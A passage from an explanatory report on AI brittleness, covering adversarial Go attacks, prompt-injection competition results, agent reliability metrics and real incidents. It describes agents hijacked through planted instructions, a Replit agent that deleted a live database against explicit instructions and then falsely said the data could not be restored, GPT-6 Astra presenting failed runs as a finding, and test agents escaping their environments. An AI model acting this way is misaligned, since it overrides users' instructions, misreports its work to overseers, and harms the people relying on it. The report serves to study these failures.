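*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that protect against differently shaped sets of changes, and several negative results about the method. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot currently scale mathematical safety proofs to the largest models, and that such proofs assume that conditions in use match those in testing. A regulator could ask for a certified radius for an image classifier, but no comparable certificate exists for a chatbot.

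### Superhuman Go programs

Even a highly skilled AI system can have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. The board game Go is a good test of this, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and have trained against an opponent that was trying to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

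The attacking program was so bad at Go that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo because KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that formed a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

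KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
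|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions added to training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the repeatedly retrained program won only 4% when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes few resources. But an attacker can adapt after the defender has finished training. Training the attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

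These studies show that a highly skilled AI system can still be vulnerable to attack, but not how often this happens. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against an opponent with the same blind spots, and other training methods might work better. Still, Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, and a beginner can quickly learn to defend against the ring attack. If three sensible defences failed in Go, developers of less restricted systems have little reason to expect an easy solution.

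### Prompt injection

Attackers can use any text they like against a language model. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's safeguards. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page, code file or other material that the model will read while working for someone else. NIST also calls this agent hijacking.

A language model may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it is working on, because it receives that material and its real instructions as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but models have no strict barrier between them. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction may only write something odd, but an AI agent can act on it, for example by hiding an urgent email from its user or inserting a security flaw into a program.

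Adversarial training is harder here than with images, because attackers are no longer limited to small changes to each example. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers need specific examples of failures to train against, so they keep patching weaknesses as attackers find new ones.

The largest recent test of indirect injection was a public competition supported by the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several AI companies. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

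Even these low success rates matter, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5% would give a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a rate of 0.5% would give a 39% chance in a hundred. These figures are only a rough guide, since real attempts are not independent. But for every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

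The competition does not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker cannot respond to the agent.

Other recent tests produced very different figures:

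- *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found that 5.6% of 14,560 runs ended in full success for the attacker, while the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%.
- *INFUSE* (2026) reported an average success rate of 19.6% across a range of models that included small open ones.
- *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that control physical equipment, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-6, and reported success rates for indirect injection between 82% and 91%. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation.

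The last result is alarming, but the sample may be small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 11 trials per model, in which case the whole range between models would come from one extra success. Results also depend on the scoring method. In the DeepSeek test, 2.0% of runs counted as partial compliance under one method and 7.3% under another. So there is no single figure for how well language models resist attack, and a legal limit on the attack success rate would mean little unless it also specified the number of tries, the attacker's knowledge, the agent's tools and the definition of success.

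### How well safeguards hold

Official assessments agree that safeguards have improved and that determined attackers still get past them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the success rate of prompt injection at about one half when attackers have ten tries, based on figures from AI developers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the rate had been falling but "remains relatively high", and that progress on worst-case robustness was slow.

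The clearest sign of progress is that attacks now take more work. The UK's AI Security Institute employs specialists to look for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety rules in general rather than for a single request. Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. But every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

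A few extra hours will deter a casual user but probably not a criminal group or a government. *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. This is compatible with the British result, because attacks can take longer while the cost of defence rises even faster.

Developers increasingly combine several safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and a separate monitor. An attacker who can test the whole system will look for an input that passes every layer, so the combined protection may be much weaker than it would be if the layers failed independently. With independent failures, three layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would let through only one attack in a thousand.

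Operators can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can do, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet or editing files. These restrictions can hold even when an attacker has fooled the model, and a regulator can check them without knowing why the model was fooled. But they make the agent less useful, and some jobs require the same access that an attacker would want.

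## Are newer and more capable systems less brittle?

AI models have become much more capable since 2024. If more capable models were also less brittle, the problem might shrink by itself as developers replaced old systems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this trend in AI agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They ran the agents several times on the same tasks, both as written and with small changes, but did not test attacks. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while an overall reliability score rose only slightly.

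### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than NIST does. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge equipment that can kill people, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve scores, each from 0 to 1, to measure these qualities in AI agents.

Consistency means that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

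(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 0 if the agent succeeds at a task half the time. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the score is 0.8², or 0.64, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. The researchers wanted to separate consistency from accuracy, and a company can plan around a task that it knows the agent can't do. Other consistency scores compare which actions an agent takes in different runs, their order, and the time and money each run uses.

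Robustness is the part closest to brittleness. Its score is

min(accuracy under changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy, 1)

An agent that solves 75% of tasks as written and 63% after a change scores 0.84 (63 ÷ 75). Each agent gets a separate score for software faults, altered data formats and reworded requests.

Predictability depends on whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives users no help in choosing which answers to check. The main predictability score, based on a measure called the Brier score, covers both:

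1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

In this study, safety means only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. If 4% of tasks involve a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 0.98.

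The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

### The experiment

The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and people typically get more than 90% right. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, with a simulated customer and a database of bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

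Each agent did every task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, so any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers also altered the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM. They injected faults such as timeouts and error messages into the agents' software calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

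### What improved and what did not

Consistency remained low, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action across runs, but not in the same order.

Rewording a request also continued to cause failures, and the latest models were only modestly better at handling this. Scores for reworded requests on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, range from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the best score solved only about half of its tasks, so this kind of robustness does not require high accuracy.

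Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violations involved money, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Most agents scored close to 1 when software calls failed or data formats changed. The fault test was fairly gentle, though, so high scores on it may overstate how robust the agents are. The test software retried a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would outlast all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so roughly 2% of calls ended in failure.

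The dashboard's figures for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents show where the overall gains come from.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability, and much of that could be a side effect of accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would have a predictability score of 0.32 if it solved 16.7% of tasks and 0.83 if it solved 80%, even though it had become no better at recognising its own failures.

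Whether the overall gain is "small" depends partly on the measure. Robustness could not have risen by much, because it was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent. The most accurate agent falls 0.15 short of a perfect reliability score, about half the least accurate agent's shortfall of 0.31, while its share of unsolved tasks is about a quarter as large. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.9. These results support the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy, but not the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

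### How far the result can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, and another scaffold could produce quite different results. Reducing randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice. The equal weights in the overall score are also a choice, and they may not suit every use. A company that wants an agent to brainstorm, for example, would not want the same ideas every time.

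The small number of tasks also makes recent models harder to compare. A single τ-bench task is worth almost four percentage points, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Having only five runs per task can also make agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, its outcome consistency over five runs will average about 0.71, compared with a true value of 0.64, because five successes in a row are common.

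Errors in a benchmark can make agents look worse than they are. When the researchers removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so wrong answer keys are a less likely explanation for weaknesses in those areas.

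The researchers also had to correct two problems in their own work. Their first formula for outcome consistency scored every task on which the five runs disagreed as zero, and some agents had been finding the GAIA answers on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The final version fixed the formula, blocked access to the answers and added newer models. According to Princeton University, the general trend still held. The newer models were clearly more accurate, but on GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

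### Would enough capability solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability because current agents are too far from perfect accuracy. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, but only in the case of perfect accuracy. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence.

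Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent must be nearly perfect before its accuracy guarantees a high score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of all runs, about the highest accuracy in the study. If it always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, its outcome consistency is 1. If it has an 80% chance on every task, the score is only 0.36. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, so the two can be very different to work with despite having the same accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.96.

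The researchers expect agents to remain well short of perfect accuracy, because benchmark designers keep producing harder tasks as models improve. This argument applies better to benchmarks than to jobs, since a task like changing a flight booking doesn't get much harder from year to year. An agent could eventually become accurate enough at such a task that separate consistency scores would add little, but only in the conditions in which someone had measured its accuracy.

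In late November 2026 the dashboard still had no results for models released after May. That month Google DeepMind published a different test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which includes newer models but asks single questions instead of giving agents long tasks. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November flagship, scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

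Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Of the remaining mistakes, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

Still, the comparison between models gives some support to the view that more capable models are more reliable. Each of the top five models solved every group at least once, but the share of groups it solved every time was 7.6 to 19.5 percentage points lower. For the worst of the 18 models, the gap between the two shares was 80.1 points. On simple questions, the best models are far more dependable than the weakest, but not dependable enough for a job that allows no mistakes.

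### Brittleness and lack of skill

A model can also fail because it isn't good enough at a task, even in familiar conditions. More training may well fix that, so not every failure should count as brittleness.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave models some of its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch still counts this as failure, because someone would have to reject or revise every piece of work. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

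Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index was therefore a poor guide to which would do better work at Epoch.

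Most of the weaknesses Epoch describes concern skill. In November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. To show that a model was brittle, Epoch would need to compare the model's work on a task with its work on a slightly altered version.

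Two findings have more to do with predictability. In November, models preferred their own work to better work by people. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too small a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person might also set the limit too low, but Astra's report gave readers no hint that anything had gone wrong. A separate Epoch test of whether agents could discover a new training method offered a similar lesson. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that the agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a method that people had devised.

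AI agents are quickly becoming more skilled. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks the share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. But agents rarely get every part of a long project right. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the same model met all the requirements only 3% of the time on 91 simulated office projects, each based on several weeks of emails, meeting transcripts and other files.

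### Assisting a person and acting unattended

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how it is used. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person, such as coding assistants, from agents that act without anyone checking first. If a programmer reviews each suggestion, a bad one is mostly a nuisance. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant, but the researchers would not accept it as an unattended system.

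One compromise is to let an agent handle the cases it is confident about and have people check the rest. This works only if the agent has good discrimination, meaning that it is usually less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 100 of them wrong, and staff have time to check the 200 in which it has the least confidence. They would catch all 100 errors if the agent's discrimination were perfect, but only about 20 if it had none. The most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard scores 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so staff would catch only a few more than 20. Even the best discrimination score, 0.75, would probably leave about half of the errors unchecked.

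Using a second agent as a checker may not help much either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so a company can't assume that the second will catch the first's mistakes. They would rather an agent stop and ask for help when its reasoning is incomplete, which they count as reliable behaviour.

Tests of unattended office work suggest that agents still need close supervision. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models independently, tested them on 657 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. The best model, Claude Fable 5, achieved 48.6% of the objectives without breaking any rules. This score combines skill with compliance with rules, so it can't show how many of the failures were due to brittleness.

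Human review also works better for some tasks than for others. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A person can often see at a glance that a chart is bad, but a reviewer could have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding only by asking why 22% of the runs had returned no answer and then checking the experiment's settings.

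## How have AI systems failed in use?

When an AI system causes harm, people often disagree about whether the model, the software around it, or the people who relied on it failed. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, each needing different safeguards.

| Level | What goes wrong | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The model, its data or its supporting software produces a wrong result | Validation, source checks, monitoring for drift |
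| Operating loop | The system picks the wrong action, skips a check, or stops or asks for help too late, even though its individual outputs look plausible | Automatic checks, rollback, escalation to a person |
| Agent conduct | The system does something that nobody authorised, or that is dishonest or unsafe | Minimal permissions, independent approval of actions, kill switches |
| Network and governance | Several connected systems amplify an error, or the organisation in charge fails to catch it | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

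A serious incident can involve all four levels, as when AI agents in security tests got out of the test environment and reached real systems.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists new cases in the public AI Incident Database, says the water swept the car into a waterway in San Antonio. The Next Web (2026) reported that no one was hurt.

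The car had detected the danger, so this looks like a failure of the operating loop, and better water detection might not have helped. Waymo responded the same day, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These measures did not make the cars any better at handling floods. Four days later Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, but the company had no permanent fix when it reported the defect.

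Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a passenger told a local television station that his car reached 70 mph and that "no one was picking up".

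Waymo identified two causes. Its software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones, which is a component failure. It also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a fault in the operating loop. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on June 16, and started returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed for construction (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

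California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. A Waymo car had also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

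Two other Waymo recalls involved cars that at first behaved correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's software update failed, because most of the known violations happened after it. The other recall came after a collision. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

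These cases weaken the suggestion that fleet-wide updates make early rules less necessary. Waymo can change the software in all its cars within weeks, but this only helps if the change works. The recall documents describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes before the DMV imposed its ban. The ban also shows that a regulator can write a clear rule without knowing why a system fails, since anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway. However, riders lose all freeway trips, including the great majority that would presumably have gone well.

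It is hard to tell from these counts whether any of the updates helped. The counts leave out the closed lanes that cars handled correctly, and the failures come in clusters, probably because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same roadworks. Pan and colleagues show why clustering matters, using older Californian records of how often test cars left self-driving mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the variance was about twice what independent events would produce, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the decline from zero.

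### Crashes per mile

Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An earlier paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries per mile. Both figures come from the company. The paper compared driving on surface streets, so it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

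The 95% figure, if right, is compatible with all of the recalls. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.01 in ordinary conditions. If one robotaxi mile in 10,000 involves something strange, such as a flood, and the crash rate on those miles is 100 times the human average, those miles would add only 0.002 crashes per million miles overall. Robotaxis would still have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

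But this average holds only while strange conditions stay rare. If a regional flood or an earthquake raised their share to one mile in a hundred, the robotaxis would have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, slightly more than the human average. The comparison is a little unfair, since humans would drive worse too. Waymo's record is therefore a good argument for letting its cars drive on an ordinary day, but a much weaker one for leaving them on the road during a disaster. Crash rates also leave out near misses, such as the closed-lane incidents in the autumn.

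### Surgical navigation and recalled devices

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, its maker at the time, added AI to it in 2021. Reuters found in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Afterwards, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured.

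Two patients who had strokes after operations have sued, alleging that the TruDi system misled their surgeons about the position of the instruments. Atherton lists one of these cases, from May 2023. If the allegations are true, a component failed and the surgeon could not easily have noticed, because the instrument was inside the patient's head. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the system and any injury.

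Anyone can file a report with the FDA, and a report doesn't establish that the device caused the injury. The sharp increase in reports after 2021 might partly reflect more operations with the system or more willingness to report problems. To find out whether the change led to more injuries, investigators would need the number of operations before and after it, and records of what the screen showed during the operations that went wrong.

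Studies of recalls provide broader evidence but less information about causes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them (about 6%) accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. This suggests that many devices reach hospitals before anyone has tested them properly on patients, although a recall can also concern a part unrelated to AI.

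### Arrests after false face matches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to his driving licence photo. When detectives questioned him the next day, it became clear that he was not the man in the image, but the police did not release him until hours later. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

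Before the arrest, detectives also showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. The contractor had seen only the video, not the theft, so this added very little evidence. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the thief, and anyone comparing the photographs with the video was likely to choose him for the same reason.

A face recognition search of a large database will often produce false matches even if the software is accurate. Suppose the software wrongly matches a given image to one innocent person in 100,000. In a database of ten million licence photos, it would return about 100 innocent people, and the person the police are looking for may not be in the database. A match can give the police a lead, but they need other evidence, such as phone records or an alibi check, to find out whether it is right.

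The false match was a component failure, but the arrest was mainly a failure of governance. Williams sued, and Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement to pay him $300,000. The settlement changed police procedures but didn't require more accurate software. Police may not arrest someone based only on face recognition, or go straight from a match to a photo line-up without other evidence.

These rules apply only in Detroit. Atherton's list includes two more arrests after allegedly false matches or leads, those of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland in 2021 and Robert Dillon in Florida in 2024. The database added both cases only in mid-2026, partly because of how its editors work through old reports. Because of this delay, police elsewhere could have learned of the problem years late.

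### Invented citations and the Air Canada chatbot

Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Court rules already required lawyers to check what they file, so the judge didn't need a new rule to punish them.

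Penalties have not stopped AI-generated errors in legal documents, and large firms and specialised tools have produced them too. Atherton lists an emergency bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed in April 2026 with AI-generated errors. It also lists false quotations that reportedly came from CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers. In perhaps the most worrying case, from 2024, an Indian company law tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations, but this safeguard is much weaker once a false precedent is in a judgment.

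Pan and colleagues mention a similar failure outside the courts. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained nonexistent references and a made-up quotation from a court.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt this. Air Canada's policy did not allow it, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

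Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The correct policy was on another page of the same website, so comparing the chatbot's answers with that page could have caught the mistake. Pan and colleagues treat the case as mainly a component failure, but it seems as much a failure of governance as of the model. The ruling supports the view that existing law can deal with some AI failures, but the outcome depended on Moffatt having proof of what the chatbot had written and being willing to pursue a claim for a few hundred dollars.

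### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that provides online programming tools. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, which turned out to be false.

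The deletion was a failure of conduct because it broke an explicit instruction. But the instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow, and Replit's system let the agent delete live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Neither change depends on the model following instructions more reliably. Lemkin discovered and publicised the problem himself, and no regulator was involved.

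A milder case from February 2026 shows more clearly how a change in conditions can make an agent fail. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, work on her email. According to Atherton's list, the agent tried to delete her messages despite commands to stop. Yue wrote online that she had told it to ask before acting, and that the same procedure had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room in the model's working memory, and the instruction to ask first was lost. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

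Here the operating loop failed first, and unauthorised deletions followed. A test on a thousand small inboxes would probably have missed the problem, which appeared only when there was too much text. An email program that required the user to click before each deletion would have prevented the unauthorised deletions, even if the model had lost earlier text.

Atherton's list also includes a theft through an AI agent. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Prompt injection can therefore cause financial losses, but one theft doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

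### Blaming AI too readily or too late

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Many people suspected AI. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) reports that officials had to respond to speculation about causes ranging from malicious actors to unchecked AI. *Fortune* ran a headline blaming "rogue AI" for attacks on bank accounts and airline tickets.

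IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reported that neither officials nor Microsoft had found evidence that AI was responsible. Suspicion about the FAA was understandable, because three days earlier the agency had extended SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, to the whole country. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, attributes the FAA failure to a router that began flooding others in the air traffic system with data while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so they did not help. Microsoft traced its own outage to a fault from an earlier network upgrade, which stayed hidden until a later change exposed it.

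If the FAA had accepted the popular explanation, it might have switched off SMART and left its backup on the same network. Blaming AI too readily can delay the repair that would prevent the next failure. It also weakens the case for regulating AI, because critics can point to the false alarms. But Microsoft had an interest in clearing its own products, and it had not yet published its full report when Roda wrote.

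AI contributed indirectly to other outages that month. Advanced models now find security flaws so quickly that companies struggle to repair them all. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly installed repairs to outages at several banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for the repair work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

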